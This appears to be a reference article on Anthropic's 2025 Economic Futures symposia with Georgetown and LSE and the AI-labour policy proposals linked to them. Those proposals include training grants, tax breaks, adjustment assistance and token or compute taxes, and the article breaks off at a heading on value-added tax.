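# Anthropic's 2025 Economic Futures symposia on AI and jobs

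## The program and its meetings in Washington and London

The Economic Futures symposia were two half-day meetings in autumn 2025 on what governments should do about the effects of artificial intelligence on jobs and the economy. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models, ran one with Georgetown University in Washington in September and the other with the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE) on 5 November. Researchers and policy specialists presented proposals, some of which the organizers had chosen through an open call. Both meetings were part of Anthropic's Economic Futures Program, which funds research, holds policy discussions and publishes data on how people use Claude at work.

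The two half-day meetings are worth recording because of what Anthropic published afterwards. In October 2025 it released a survey of policy ideas that drew on the Washington meeting, and in June 2026 it released a framework of proposals under its own name. Anthropic had gone from asking outsiders how governments should respond to its technology to advising governments itself, so it matters whose ideas it heard and which ones it kept.

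### Why Anthropic started the program

A month before the launch, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), published on 28 May, that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10-20% within one to five years. He was referring to junior jobs in fields such as technology, finance, law and consulting.

Amodei based the forecast on a change he expected in how companies use AI. At the time, people used the models mainly for augmentation, working through a task together with the AI. He expected companies to shift, perhaps within a couple of years, towards automation, handing over the whole task. Employers would then stop opening new posts and refilling empty ones, and the public would notice only afterwards. He admitted that it was strange for a company to warn people about its own product, but thought AI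 producers had a duty to do so. He also wanted lawmakers to start debating remedies, including taxes on AI companies.

Anthropic announced the Economic Futures Program on 27 June 2025. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI’s economic impact*, broke the news for Semafor and tied the launch directly to Amodei's predictions, which had by then annoyed the Trump administration. The company's own announcement was more restrained, and did not mention his warning or give an unemployment figure. Anthropic wrote that there were early signs of an effect on the workforce, and argued that the debate had plenty of opinions but needed data.

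Sarah Heck, then Anthropic's head of policy programs and partnerships, took the same position. She told Albergotti that she would like the program to be as "politically agnostic" as possible, and the company said it intended to fund researchers from diverse ideological backgrounds. In a TechCrunch interview reprinted in BusinessGhana's *As job losses loom Anthropic launches program to track AI's economic fallout*, the reporter asked Heck whether a key goal was to find ways of limiting job losses. She replied that the key goal was to find out what was happening, and that the changes could be good as well as bad.

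Anthropic presented the program as open-minded, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already made a forecast. The two positions are compatible because Amodei was describing something that could happen. Rivals had already questioned his forecast. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said in the week of the launch that his company worked with businesses of every kind and had seen no evidence of them replacing entry-level workers wholesale.

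The evidence since then fits Lightcap's view better than the early end of Amodei's range. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*, reported that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, had found no material rise in US unemployment from AI by July 2026. The rate in June was 4.2%. Unemployment had not risen more among people whose jobs contain many tasks that users automate with Claude than among people in less exposed jobs. McCrory did find that hiring into the exposed jobs had softened for young workers, the group Amodei was worried about.

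Amodei's account of how AI will affect jobs has varied. In May 2026 he suggested that when AI automates 90% of a job, people expand the remaining 10% and produce far more. A month later he said that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology. The five-year version of his warning runs to 2030, so it is too early to judge whether it was right.

### Grants, forums and data

Anthropic's program had three parts: research grants, forums for policy proposals, and economic data. The theory was that better data would improve research, which would in turn improve policy.

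Anthropic offered grants of $10,000 to $50,000 for empirical work on AI's economic effects, plus $5,000 in credit for running analyses on Claude, and asked recipients to share their findings within six months. Heck told TechCrunch that the results did not necessarily have to go through peer review. Albergotti reported plans for 20 to 50 awards, so the company could have spent at most $2.5 million on the first round, excluding credits.

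The data pillar involved expanding the Anthropic Economic Index, the company's published data on the work tasks people use Claude for, so that researchers could follow changes over time. The symposia were the policy pillar.

The 2025 schedule left too little time for the program's pillars to support each other as intended. Anthropic planned to issue the first grants in mid-August, so a recipient who took the full six months would have reported in February 2026, well after both symposia. Unless some grantees finished very early, presenters in Washington and London had to rely on the Index and existing research.

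In the fall of 2025, Anthropic committed $10 million to expand the program, funding both research and more symposia, according to its October 2025 paper *Preparing for AI’s economic impact*, which set out nine categories of policy ideas. In July 2026, Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* described a $200 million fund that will make no direct grant below $1 million, with most expected to be between $5 million and $30 million. Anthropic said it had found many small grants hard to manage at once. An individual economist with a good dataset and a $40,000 budget, roughly the kind of applicant the 2025 program was for, can no longer apply alone.

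### The call for proposals

Anthropic asked for briefs of two to three pages for the symposia. Each had to make a concrete recommendation, based on empirical evidence, that a government or organization could adopt within 18 months, and explain which policy levers it would use and how to win the support of the affected parties. The call covered how firms and workers adapt to productivity gains, how people move between jobs, fiscal policy, and social insurance. Successful applicants received travel and accommodation, an honorarium, access to the policymakers and industry leaders attending, and possibly later help with putting their ideas into practice.

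Some of the suggested questions were about handling disruption from AI, such as how to combine retraining, income support and job matching for people in transition, or how states could stay solvent as AI changes the economy. Others were about increasing the use of AI, including which regulatory reforms would release AI's potential for economic growth and how to lower the barriers for small businesses. Anthropic also invited proposals on subjects not on the list.

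Applications for the Washington meeting were due by 25 July 2025, four weeks after the launch. Anthropic initially announced the same deadline for both meetings and gave the second location only as "Europe". It later named London as the location and extended that meeting's deadline to 12 September. LSE (2025) published its own version of the call on 20 August.

Deadlines like these favor people who already have a proposal, which is not necessarily a fault if the aim is to gather workable ideas fast. The 18-month test is more puzzling. It would suit a training subsidy or a change to the tax code, but not a national value-added tax in the United States or a sovereign wealth fund holding stakes in AI companies, both of which appear in the October 2025 paper. Anthropic also drew on conversations with advisers and independent researchers for that paper, so its ideas did not all have to come from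 the symposium.

### The Economic Advisory Council

Some of those advisers sat on the Economic Advisory Council, a group of outside economists that Anthropic had announced on 28 April 2025, two months before the program. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Forms Council to Explore AI’s Economic Implications* lists eight founding members:

- Tyler Cowen, George Mason University
- Oeindrila Dube, University of Chicago
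- John Horton, MIT Sloan School of Management
- Anton Korinek, University of Virginia
- John List, University of Chicago
- Ioana Marinescu, University of Pennsylvania
- Tomas Philipson, a former acting chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers
- Silvana Tenreyro, LSE

Hendrick (2025), in *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council*, put the number of council members at ten in June. Verdict had reported that Anthropic planned to add members over time, so two more may have joined in the intervening weeks, but Hendrick did not name them.

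The Council's formal role was to advise Anthropic on AI's effects on labor markets, growth and society, and to point out where the Index should expand. Korinek described the role to Hendrick as guiding research and giving feedback on the company's assessments of economic impact. Amodei described a more public purpose, telling Axios that the Council was there to help stoke debate.

The Council's members also supplied policy ideas. Four of the eight appear in the October 2025 paper: Cowen on faster permits, which he supports, Marinescu on insurance for people who lose jobs to AI, Korinek on taxing AI, and Horton on value-added taxes. Anthropic discloses that all four are Council members, but a reader who takes the paper as a record of what the open call produced will overestimate how open the process was.

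Korinek takes no payment for the role, to stay independent as a researcher. *Future tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), a paper on taxation for the Brookings Institution, carries an editor's note that also describes the position as unpaid and adds that Anthropic had no input into the analysis. Hendrick reports this arrangement only for Korinek, so it may not apply to the rest of the Council.

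### Washington, September 2025

Georgetown University's McCourt School of Public Policy hosted the first symposium on the university's Capitol Campus. The exact day is uncertain, but the school published its report on 18 September, so the meeting had happened by then. Semafor's *Anthropic presses lawmakers on AI's economic impact* (2025) places Amodei and Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who ran its policy work, in Washington in the week of 15 September. That week is a reasonable guess for the symposium too. Amodei and Clark also spoke at a different Anthropic event, the Futures Forum at Union Station, on Monday 15 September, so the two events are easy to confuse.

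The fullest account of the day is the McCourt School of Public Policy's *McCourt and Anthropic explore the promise and uncertainty posed by AI’s impacts*. Amodei opened by calling for urgent thinking about how society can share the immense wealth that AI systems create, so that no part of the world misses out. The May warning to Axios had been about young people failing to find work, while the Georgetown remarks, at least as McCourt reports them, were about distribution. Carole Roan Gresenz, the school's dean, asked the audience to keep people at the center of their thinking about AI and argued for giving policy leaders both technical training and ethical grounding.

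Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, then took questions from Cowen, and their conversation covered the labor force, geopolitics, energy and economic policy. McCourt introduces Cowen as chairman and faculty director of the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, and does not mention that he also advised Anthropic as a member of its Council. Cowen is an independent-minded economist and may well have pressed Clark hard, but McCourt reports only the topics they discussed.

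The best-documented talk was by Andreas Kern, a McCourt professor who studies central banks, credit markets and financial crises. Kern proposed using AI to build early warning systems for financial downturns. Many central banks already look for patterns that show how stable their banking systems are, and Kern argued that AI models can help find them. The same tools could help economists clean and analyze their data. McCourt's summary doesn't describe any test of such a system against past crises, so it is hard to tell how developed the idea was.

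Most of this was about what AI can do for policymakers, which is the reverse of what the call had asked for. At the end, Kern turned to policy for an AI economy. He expected profound effects on who gains and who loses, and recommended adaptable education and labor policies, along with safety nets fit for the future. He also thought governments would have to manage whether people see the transition as fair, and that this would matter as much as managing the economic shifts. Few economists would give perceptions that much weight, and unfortunately the published account doesn't go any further.

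Little information is available about the remaining talks. According to McCourt, the speakers came from global, federal and state institutions, and their subjects ranged from small businesses to the US immigration system. The October 2025 paper identifies one of them as a Washington speaker, Abigail Ball, executive director of the think tank American Compass, who presented a grant for employers that train workers on the job. Anthropic's *Economic Futures Symposium proposals* page covered both the speakers who gave "lightning talks" and the awardees who did not present on stage. The full list of names has not turned up. Anthropic credits several more outside researchers in the October paper, and some of them may have spoken at Georgetown, but the paper does not place them there.

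Off campus, Anthropic was asking for some of the policies its guests were discussing. Amodei and Clark had come to Washington to press lawmakers and officials for export controls and national transparency rules, and Amodei told reporters that they would also push for a federal policy on job automation. At a summit covered in Axios' *Washington's next big debate* (2025), he suggested that the government would probably have to provide for people during the transition and might want to tax AI companies to fund it. Clark called for a policy response as large as the disruption Anthropic expected over the next five years.

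The White House was not persuaded. Jacob Helberg, an economic adviser there, told the same summit that the idea of the government holding every displaced worker's hand underestimates how resourceful people are, and that private industry would adapt better than a top-down plan. Two Democrats offered more specific proposals. Representative Ro Khanna wanted a public agency to hire young people for a few years to keep their skills from deteriorating, and Senator Mark Kelly wanted a trust fund that technology companies would pay into. Given the administration's skepticism, a symposium of outside experts was useful to Anthropic, whatever its value as research, because it showed that people other than the company's executives thought the problem deserved a policy.

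### London, 5 November 2025

LSE's Data Science Institute co-hosted the second meeting, which launched the program's European branch. Anthropic said beforehand that more than a hundred experts from government, academia and civil society would attend. It also promised grants and Claude credits for researchers in the UK and the EU, and more detailed data on how Europeans use AI.

McCrory presented the latest findings from the Index. For example, according to the company's announcement of the European branch, coding was the most common use of Claude across Europe, while in the UK it was help with academic research, writing and educational material.

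LSE's *Symposium explores the policy and research priorities needed to maximise AI's economic* (2025) names three other speakers. Anna Thomas is founding co-director of the Institute for the Future of Work. Anna Valero is a distinguished policy fellow at LSE's Centre for Economic Performance, where she directs the growth program. Maximilian Kasy is a professor of economics at Oxford. LSE mentions proposals from the open call and research by leading people in the field, and the three seem to be among the invited researchers. There is no public record of what they proposed at the symposium, and inferring it from their extensive published work would be guesswork. LSE's account leaves out the authors who won a place through the open call.

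The day ended with three roundtables: one on labor market interventions and automation, one on fiscal policy and social insurance, and one on government capacity and measurement. Valero and Sir Tim Besley, an LSE economist, each chaired one, but LSE does not say which, or who chaired the third. The organizers wanted candid conversation, which may be why no conclusions have appeared.

Cosmina Dorobantu, a professor in practice at the Data Science Institute, posed the questions that best show what the hosts hoped to learn. She asked whether AI would displace workers and reduce labor's share of national income, which workers stood to lose, how governments could build the capacity to track AI adoption, and what fiscal tools would keep the benefits from going to only a few people.

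### How the meetings differed

Anthropic's chief executive and its head of policy spoke at the Georgetown event in Washington. The only Anthropic speaker LSE names for London is McCrory, an economist with data to present. Sending senior leaders to Washington makes sense because Anthropic wanted a federal policy, and this aim seems to have influenced the topics discussed there. The reported subjects in Washington included geopolitics, energy and immigration, while the London program kept mostly to labor markets, public finance and the workings of government.

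The meetings also differed in format. McCourt describes speeches, an onstage interview and presentations in Washington, with questions from the audience. The London meeting ended with discussion among the participants, and one of its roundtables was devoted to measurement. LSE had asked for data-driven research as well as policy proposals, whereas Anthropic's call for both meetings had stressed concrete recommendations.

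None of the known outside speakers appeared at both symposia. Those in Washington came from American institutions, among them Mercatus and American Compass, which are both right of center but disagree about a great deal, including free trade. Those in London came from two British universities and an institute that studies work. So few speakers are known from either event that this is weak evidence on whether Heck got the political mix she wanted.

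The Washington meeting also had a much clearer influence on what Anthropic published. The October 2025 paper came out on the 14th, about a month after the Washington meeting at Georgetown and three weeks before the London meeting at LSE. Anthropic already had some of the London submissions and could have drawn on them, but the discussions at LSE came too late to shape the paper.

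## Proposals to train, keep and support workers

In its October 2025 paper, Anthropic grouped nine categories of policy ideas by how much AI might disrupt work. Four were for nearly any scenario, including one with little harm to the labor market. Two were for a moderate scenario, in which a large part of the workforce loses jobs or pay, and three were for a fast-moving scenario with dramatic job losses and rising inequality. The company called the ideas starting points and said they did not necessarily represent its positions.

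| Scenario | Category | Whose idea, where Anthropic names someone |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly any | Workforce training grants | Abigail Ball and Oren Cass, American Compass |
| Nearly any | Tax incentives to retain and retrain workers | Revana Sharfuddin, Mercatus Center |
| Nearly any | Closing corporate tax loopholes | David Gamage, tax policy expert |
| Nearly any | Faster permits for AI infrastructure | Anthropic's own position, with support from Tyler Cowen |
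| Moderate | Adjustment assistance for displaced workers | Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning; Ioana Marinescu |
| Moderate | Taxes on compute or tokens | Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood |
| Fast-moving | Sovereign wealth funds with AI stakes | Emma Casey, Emma Rockall and Helena Roy, for a British version |
| Fast-moving | Value-added taxes | John Horton |
| Fast-moving | New revenue, such as a business wealth tax | David Gamage |

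Ball is the only one of these people who Anthropic says was at the Washington meeting. Four others were members of Anthropic's Council, and Sharfuddin, Mittal and Manning may have come through the open call or some other way.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Eight months later, in June, Anthropic (2026) published its own recommendations for the United States, the Economic Policy Framework. In an accompanying post, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company said it was willing to help fund the measures. According to Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), no other leading AI developer had published such a framework.

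Anthropic kept the three scenarios but attached unemployment rates to them:

- **Tier 1, about 5%:** training grants, retention tax credits, wage insurance, easier occupational licensing, better job matching, and investment accounts that would eventually cover all working-age adults.
- **Tier 2, about 10%:** longer unemployment benefits, support for workers in hard-hit sectors, and monthly payments to people whose benefits have run out.
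- **Tier 3, above historical peaks:** long-term income replacement and new taxes to pay for it. Anthropic says it is not yet ready to advocate specific policies for this tier.

The United States was in Tier 1 when the framework came out. Anthropic chose unemployment as the main trigger because people understand it and governments measure it regularly, but it also wants governments to watch wages, underemployment and how many people are in the labor force. That caution seems right, because the weaker hiring of young workers that McCrory found had barely affected the unemployment rate.

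### Paying employers to train

Ball and Cass want the government to pay employers about $10,000 a year for each trainee they take on. Cass, the chief economist of the think tank American Compass, published a version of the idea in 2019 as a remedy for an education system built around college. The details are in American Compass' *A proposal for funding employer-led noncollege pathways instead of higher education failure*.

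A trainee might work at least 15 hours a week and spend at least 15 more in a certified program, which could be run by an employer, an industry association, a union partnership or a community college. The money would go straight to the employer, much as tuition aid goes to colleges. It would cover wages of $13 an hour for the 15 hours of work, and the employer would pay for the training. Trainees could move to another firm that offered better pay or training. Cass would limit how long anyone could stay a trainee and would exclude people who already earn high wages.

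Federal and state governments spend more than $200 billion a year on higher education, and Cass would shift half of it to the grant over ten years. By the end, $100 billion a year would pay for 10 million trainees. The cut to colleges is deliberate, because Cass thinks community colleges will listen to employers only if they can no longer get the same money by enrolling students.

Cass's strongest evidence concerns the failure of existing federal training. Mathematica, a research company, ran a randomized trial of two large programs under the Workforce Investment Act. It randomly assigned applicants in 28 local areas to be eligible for basic services only, for basic services plus career counseling and job-search help, or for all of these plus training. The training group earned less than the counseling group during the first 15 months, when more of its members were in class, and about the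 same in the next 15. Fewer than half of those who trained for a particular occupation ended up working in it. But the trial was a weak test of training itself, because people offered training were not much more likely than the others to get any.

Cass cites no trial of the grant, and poor results from government programs do not show that employers would do better. The closest support comes from sectoral programs, which prepare people for jobs that local employers need to fill. Anthropic cites research by Lawrence Katz and colleagues on one such program, WorkAdvance, as evidence of significant income gains. But sectoral programs usually screen applicants, and they pay a training provider, whose incentives differ from an employer's.

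The Department of Labor already has a much smaller scheme that reimburses employers for part of their actual training costs, depending on outcomes. It awarded more than $86 million in September 2025, enough to pay for about 8,600 of Cass's trainees for a year.

Employers could waste the grant by relabeling ordinary work as training, or by collecting $10,000 for training they would have provided anyway. Cass accepts that some of this will happen, but says the grant should be compared with the money governments now spend on college courses that do little for students' careers. He would make programs publish completion rates and later earnings, print the grant on each paycheck, and let trainees report sham programs. American Compass' *Workforce Training Grant*, a shorter version of the proposal, would also have the Labor Department decertify programs that underperform.

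These checks should catch bad training, but not good programs that employers would have paid for without the grant. To measure how often that happens, researchers would need to compare firms that receive the money with similar firms that do not, which would be possible if the grant launched in a few states first, as Cass suggests.

In Tier 1, Anthropic recommends "workforce training grants", nearly the same name Ball and Cass use. Its version would fund employer-connected programs that place people in jobs with strong current demand. Unlike theirs, it includes no $10,000 payment per trainee and no cut to higher education. Ball's talk may well have influenced the recommendation, but the similar name does not prove it, because training grants are a common policy and Anthropic cites Katz and colleagues for the idea, not American Compass.

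### Tax breaks for training

*A Proactive Response to AI-Driven Job Displacement* (Sharfuddin, 2025) proposes changing the tax code instead of creating a program. Sharfuddin, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, argued that US law makes it easier for firms to invest in machines than in the people who have to use them. A company that buys an AI server can deduct the full cost in the year of purchase. The tax law of July 2025 restored this treatment for equipment, according to the congressional Joint Economic Committee, and Sharfuddin notes that Congress made it permanent.

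Sharfuddin counts six restrictions on training. For example, the law denies a deduction for education that qualifies a worker for a new trade, so a firm can deduct a course that improves a clerk's current skills but may not be able to deduct one that trains the clerk as a technician. Another rule limits tax-free educational assistance to $5,250 per worker per year.

Suppose an employer pays $8,000 for the clerk's technical course. The first $5,250 is tax-free and the other $2,750 counts as taxable pay. A worker in the 22% federal bracket would owe $605 in income tax on that $2,750, plus payroll tax. Without the cap, the worker would owe no tax on the course. Congress set the cap in 1986, and Sharfuddin estimates it would be about $15,500 if it had kept up with inflation. The employer can normally deduct the extra $2,750 as wages, so the cap costs the worker more than the firm.

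Sharfuddin wants Congress to lift all six restrictions and let firms immediately deduct any genuine job-related training. The best direct evidence that firms would respond comes from the Netherlands, where employers could claim an extra deduction for training workers aged 40 or over. Edwin Leuven and Hessel Oosterbeek compared workers on either side of the age limit and found that training was about 15-20% more common just above it. But Sharfuddin says in a note that the difference largely reflected timing and substitution. Employers seem to have delayed training until workers turned 40, or trained a 41-year-old instead of a 39-year-old, so the total amount of training may hardly have risen.

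Commentators also dispute whether the tax code favors equipment. Sharfuddin acknowledges that until July 2025 it favored wages, because firms could deduct them immediately but had to spread the cost of most equipment over several years. American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* argues that full expensing makes the system more neutral between equipment and training. The Tax Foundation, a tax policy research group, has a narrower complaint that this argument doesn't answer. It points out that the law still denies deductions for training that would qualify employees for new jobs, which is the training people need when AI takes over their old work.

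Sharfuddin's claim about cost is less convincing. She expects the reforms to change the timing of tax revenue without permanently reducing it. This is true when a firm deducts today what it would otherwise have deducted later, but not for a course that currently earns no deduction, or for the clerk's $2,750, unless the training raises future earnings enough to make up the lost tax.

Anthropic's closest proposal to Sharfuddin's, also in Tier 1, is a multi-year tax credit for companies that adopt AI and move their workers into substantially different roles. The credit would reward firms for keeping employees, rather than subsidize courses as Sharfuddin proposes. Anthropic acknowledges that such incentives can prop up unproductive firms and attract fraud, as a pandemic relief program did. It cites economists' work on gradual automation to support the credit but does not cite Sharfuddin, so it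 could easily have developed the idea independently.

### Adjustment assistance for displaced workers

Training grants and tax breaks work through employers, so they do little for people who have already lost their jobs. For them, Mittal and Manning outlined Automation Adjustment Assistance, modeled on Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a federal program for workers who lost jobs to imports.

Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) traces the history of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). Congress created the program in 1962, when President John F. Kennedy was trying to lower tariffs and wanted to help the workers who would suffer. Eligible workers could receive extra income support, free training and help with moving costs. From 2009, those over 50 who took a lower-paid job could also claim wage insurance, which covered up to $10,000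 of the difference in pay. Congress let the program lapse in 2022, and it now serves only people approved before then.

The idea of extending Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) to automation goes back to at least 2019, the date the Federation of American Scientists gives for a TAA for Automation Act. Manning (2025), in *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI*, asked the Labor Department to explore a program for workers in high-risk occupations that could expand as data on automation and job changes came in. Marinescu, in *Resilient by Design*, proposes a similar program, with longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance for workers displaced by AI.

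According to Anthropic, Mittal and Manning would start at about $700 million a year, similar to TAA, and adjust the budget to the pace of displacement. A tax on large firms' AI revenue could pay for expansion. The rule for expanding the program matters far more than the starting budget. If AI displaced 100,000 workers in a year, $700 million would provide $7,000 each, nearly enough for the clerk's $8,000 course. If it displaced 1 million, they would get $700 each. At 10% unemployment, roughly 8 million more Americans would be out of work than at 5%, and the same budget would provide about $80 for each of them.

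Researchers disagree about how much TAA helped participants. In 2012 Mathematica reported a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant, based on a four-year comparison with other unemployed workers who did not take part. By the fourth year participants had almost caught up in employment and earnings, but they had not recovered the income they lost while training. Mathematica acknowledged that four years may have been too short, that the Great Recession fell within the study, and that participants may have differed from other workers in ways it could not observe.

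The economist Benjamin Hyman addressed the last problem by using the fact that some government investigators approved many more petitions than others. Whether a group of workers qualified therefore depended partly on which investigator handled their petition. Using 20 years of census data, Hyman estimated that workers who retrained through TAA earned $50,000 more over ten years, even though they gave up roughly $10,000 while training. The gains faded over time in states where courses were short. Hyman's study deserves more weight than Mathematica's because it deals better with the differences between participants and other workers and covers six more years. However, his estimate strictly applies only to borderline petitions, which a different investigator might have rejected.

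TAA's worse failure was missing most of the workers it was meant to help. Chinese competition may have eliminated 2 million US jobs in the early to mid-2000s, yet from 2004 to 2006 the program covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. In the 1960s, it approved no one until November 1969, partly because applicants had to show that imports resulting from trade agreements were the major cause of their job loss.

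Proving that AI caused a layoff could be even harder, since a firm may cut staff because of AI, weak sales and earlier over-hiring all at once. In GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, a review of six bills, Mittal and Manning question whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. New York now requires employers to disclose when AI automation causes a mass layoff, as OnLabor reports, but these disclosures depend on what employers are willing to admit.

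Lawmakers could avoid having to determine why each worker lost their job. The *National Workforce Transition Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from July 2026, would base eligibility on labor market indicators, so workers would not have to prove that AI was the main reason they lost their jobs. Equitable Growth suggests presuming that anyone laid off from a high-risk occupation qualifies. Both rules would help some people who lost their jobs for other reasons. Equitable Growth accepts this because the administrators of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) focused so much on excluding ineligible workers that they failed to enroll eligible ones.

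Anthropic's counterpart is the sector-specific support in Tier 2: extended income support, subsidized retraining, job-search allowances and help with relocation. These are nearly the same as TAA's benefits, but TAA is more than sixty years old and well known to labor economists, so the similarity is poor evidence that Anthropic took the measure from Mittal and Manning. Manning would target workers by occupation and Anthropic by industry, so a hospital accountant whose work AI takes over might qualify under Manning's rule but not under Anthropic's.

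Anthropic cites as evidence the same Workforce Investment Act trial that Cass used to argue against federal training. Both readings are defensible. The trial found modest earnings gains from counseling and job-search help, which Anthropic relies on, but it found no further gain from training, which is the result Cass relies on.

### Help for anyone who loses a job

Some critics oppose policies that single out AI. *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, an article in The Argument, rejects "Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders" because nobody yet knows which jobs AI will affect. A Tax Foundation piece in Fortune (2026) likewise opposes rules aimed at a specific industry or source of change. Aid only for workers displaced by AI would also be unfair, since a programmer who lost a job to AI could receive far more help than a cleaner whose employer went bankrupt.

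Anthropic seems to have accepted much of this. Its main Tier 2 measure is longer unemployment insurance for everyone who qualifies, whatever the cause of the job loss. A federal program has extended benefits in downturns since 1970, but it can start late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Anthropic wants the extension to be automatic and uniform across states. It cites studies of the Great Recession and the pandemic in which longer benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work. It also wants states to replace the old computer systems that couldn't keep up with pandemic claims.

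The American evidence for wage insurance, a Tier 1 proposal, is unusually good. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared TAA workers just above and below the eligibility cutoff at age 50. Eligibility raised the chance of employment by 8-17% in the first two years and total earnings by $18,000 over four years, and the scheme returned more to the government than it cost. Anthropic notes that results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

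Unemployment insurance does not cover young people who have never held a job, though they may be the first to feel AI's effects. Anthropic's monthly payments in Tier 2 would therefore also go to new entrants who document that they have searched for work for a period without finding it. People who moved into understaffed fields such as health care or teaching would get more.

If disruption reaches Tier 2 levels and exceeds the economy's ability to adapt, Anthropic would support regulations and incentives to control how fast firms displace workers. It insists that these apply to every firm in a field, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to competitors. This is Anthropic's boldest proposal for workers, and it has no counterpart among the nine categories of October 2025.

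## Proposals to tax AI and share its returns

Support for workers costs money, and AI could weaken the taxes that pay for it. About three quarters of US federal revenue comes from labor, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). Payroll taxes bring in about 36% of the total. Individual income taxes bring in about 49%, and only a fifth of that comes from business and investment income. Governments tax capital more lightly, and Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* points out that owners of capital can often defer the tax or move the income abroad. So if AI moves income from workers to the owners of AI, the economy could grow quickly while tax revenue lags.

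In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) estimated how AI could affect federal debt. In one scenario, AI adds half a percentage point to annual productivity growth, and both wages and profits rise for the richest fifth of households. After 30 years, federal debt is 49% of GDP lower than it would otherwise be. In another, AI adds a full percentage point, but all the extra income goes to capital, and debt is lower by the same amount. The faster growth doesn't reduce debt further because they assume an average tax rate of 15% on the capital income, compared with 25.9% on the mix of wages and profits. If the capital income were taxed at 25.9%, debt would be 94% of GDP lower. The 15% is a rough figure that depends on guesses about tax deferral and evasion, but it is hard to dispute that the capital income would be taxed at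 a lower rate than the mix.

Anthropic gives the same reason for wanting new revenue in Tier 3 of its June 2026 framework, where unemployment has passed its historical peaks. The options it lists are a higher capital gains tax, broad consumption taxes, levies on AI use, and "digital dividends" funded by taxes on the digital sector, an idea it takes from Marinescu.

### Taxes on tokens and compute

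Korinek, who has since joined Anthropic, and Lockwood argue in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026) that the right tax depends on who consumes what the economy produces. They divide the future into two stages.

In the first stage, AI does more and more of the work, but people are still the main consumers. Taxes on wages then raise less and less. In their model, the most a government can collect from them, as a share of output, is

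(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

where α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly people's working hours respond to their pay. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is about 46% of output when capital receives 40% of income, but under 10% when capital receives 90%. The government therefore has to tax what people buy, and a token tax on households that use AI is one way of doing so.

Korinek and Lockwood would exempt businesses from the token tax. A law firm that had to pay it might avoid AI even where AI was the cheapest way to do the work. The firm would also pass some of the tax on to its clients, and any that were businesses might pass it on again. A tax on final users still pushes households towards untaxed services, but it doesn't change how firms produce things.

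A compute tax falls on chips and data centers, which are capital, so it discourages companies from building them. Korinek and Lockwood compare it to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. They would mostly reserve it for a second stage, in which AI systems run companies themselves and reinvest nearly everything in more data centers and power plants. Human purchases would then be too small a share of the economy for taxes on them to fund a government, and taxing the AI systems' resources might be the only way for people to get much of the wealth.

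They treat the second stage like harvesting a forest, where taking too much each year stops growth and taking too little brings hardly any benefit. In the simplest version of the model, the best annual tax on the AI systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. Under other plausible assumptions it is about 11%, so neither figure is a usable policy recommendation.

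In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, Harvard economist Weinzierl (2025) questioned whether the second stage makes sense. If people still control the AI, governments can tax capital, as most already do, and the resulting loss of investment would hardly matter amid such abundance. If people have lost control, it is unclear why the AI would let anyone tax it. Weinzierl also thinks capital taxes help people accept the economic system as legitimate, a benefit that standard models leave out.

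A more immediate problem with a token tax is that tokens are a poor measure of value. A tax of $0.10 per million tokens is 5% when a million tokens cost $2, but 50% if the price falls to $0.20, even if Congress never votes for an increase. The writer David Friedman, whose objections The AI Daily Brief summarizes, adds that a million tokens might be spam or expert legal analysis, and that the same content can take two to three times as many tokens in Mandarin as in English. Charging a percentage of the price would solve most of this. Korinek and Lockwood's digital services tax works that way, while Anthropic's framework mentions levies on tokens, compute or revenue without choosing among them.

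The exemption for businesses is harder to deal with, because most of the revenue may come from businesses. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that over 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from API calls, in which a customer's software uses Claude directly, rather than subscriptions. Most of those customers are presumably businesses, so the version of the tax that economists like best would not apply to most of Anthropic's sales.

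There is also a case for taxing business use. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have argued that when redistribution is costly, a tax on technology that replaces workers can steer companies towards technology that makes workers more productive. Korinek and Lockwood accept this for the early part of the transition, but think steering no longer works once labor has lost most of its value.

Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* uses Korinek and Lockwood's own distinction to argue against the compute taxes now in public debate. IPS Journal replies that a tax is unlikely to stifle an industry that attracted over $250 billion of corporate investment in 2024. That figure shows the industry could afford a tax, but gives little indication of how many data centers companies would cancel or build abroad because of one. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already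 Here* instead argues for strengthening taxes on capital income in general, so that the government would not have to decide what counts as AI.

In October 2025 Anthropic listed token and compute taxes under its moderate scenario, and said they deserved serious study even though they would reduce its revenue and profit. It also suggested that taxes on AI consumption might fund training grants, which it had listed for nearly any scenario. In June 2026 it listed levies on AI use only in Tier 3. The scenarios and tiers do not match exactly, but Anthropic seems to have pushed taxes on its own product further into the future.

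### A value-added tax

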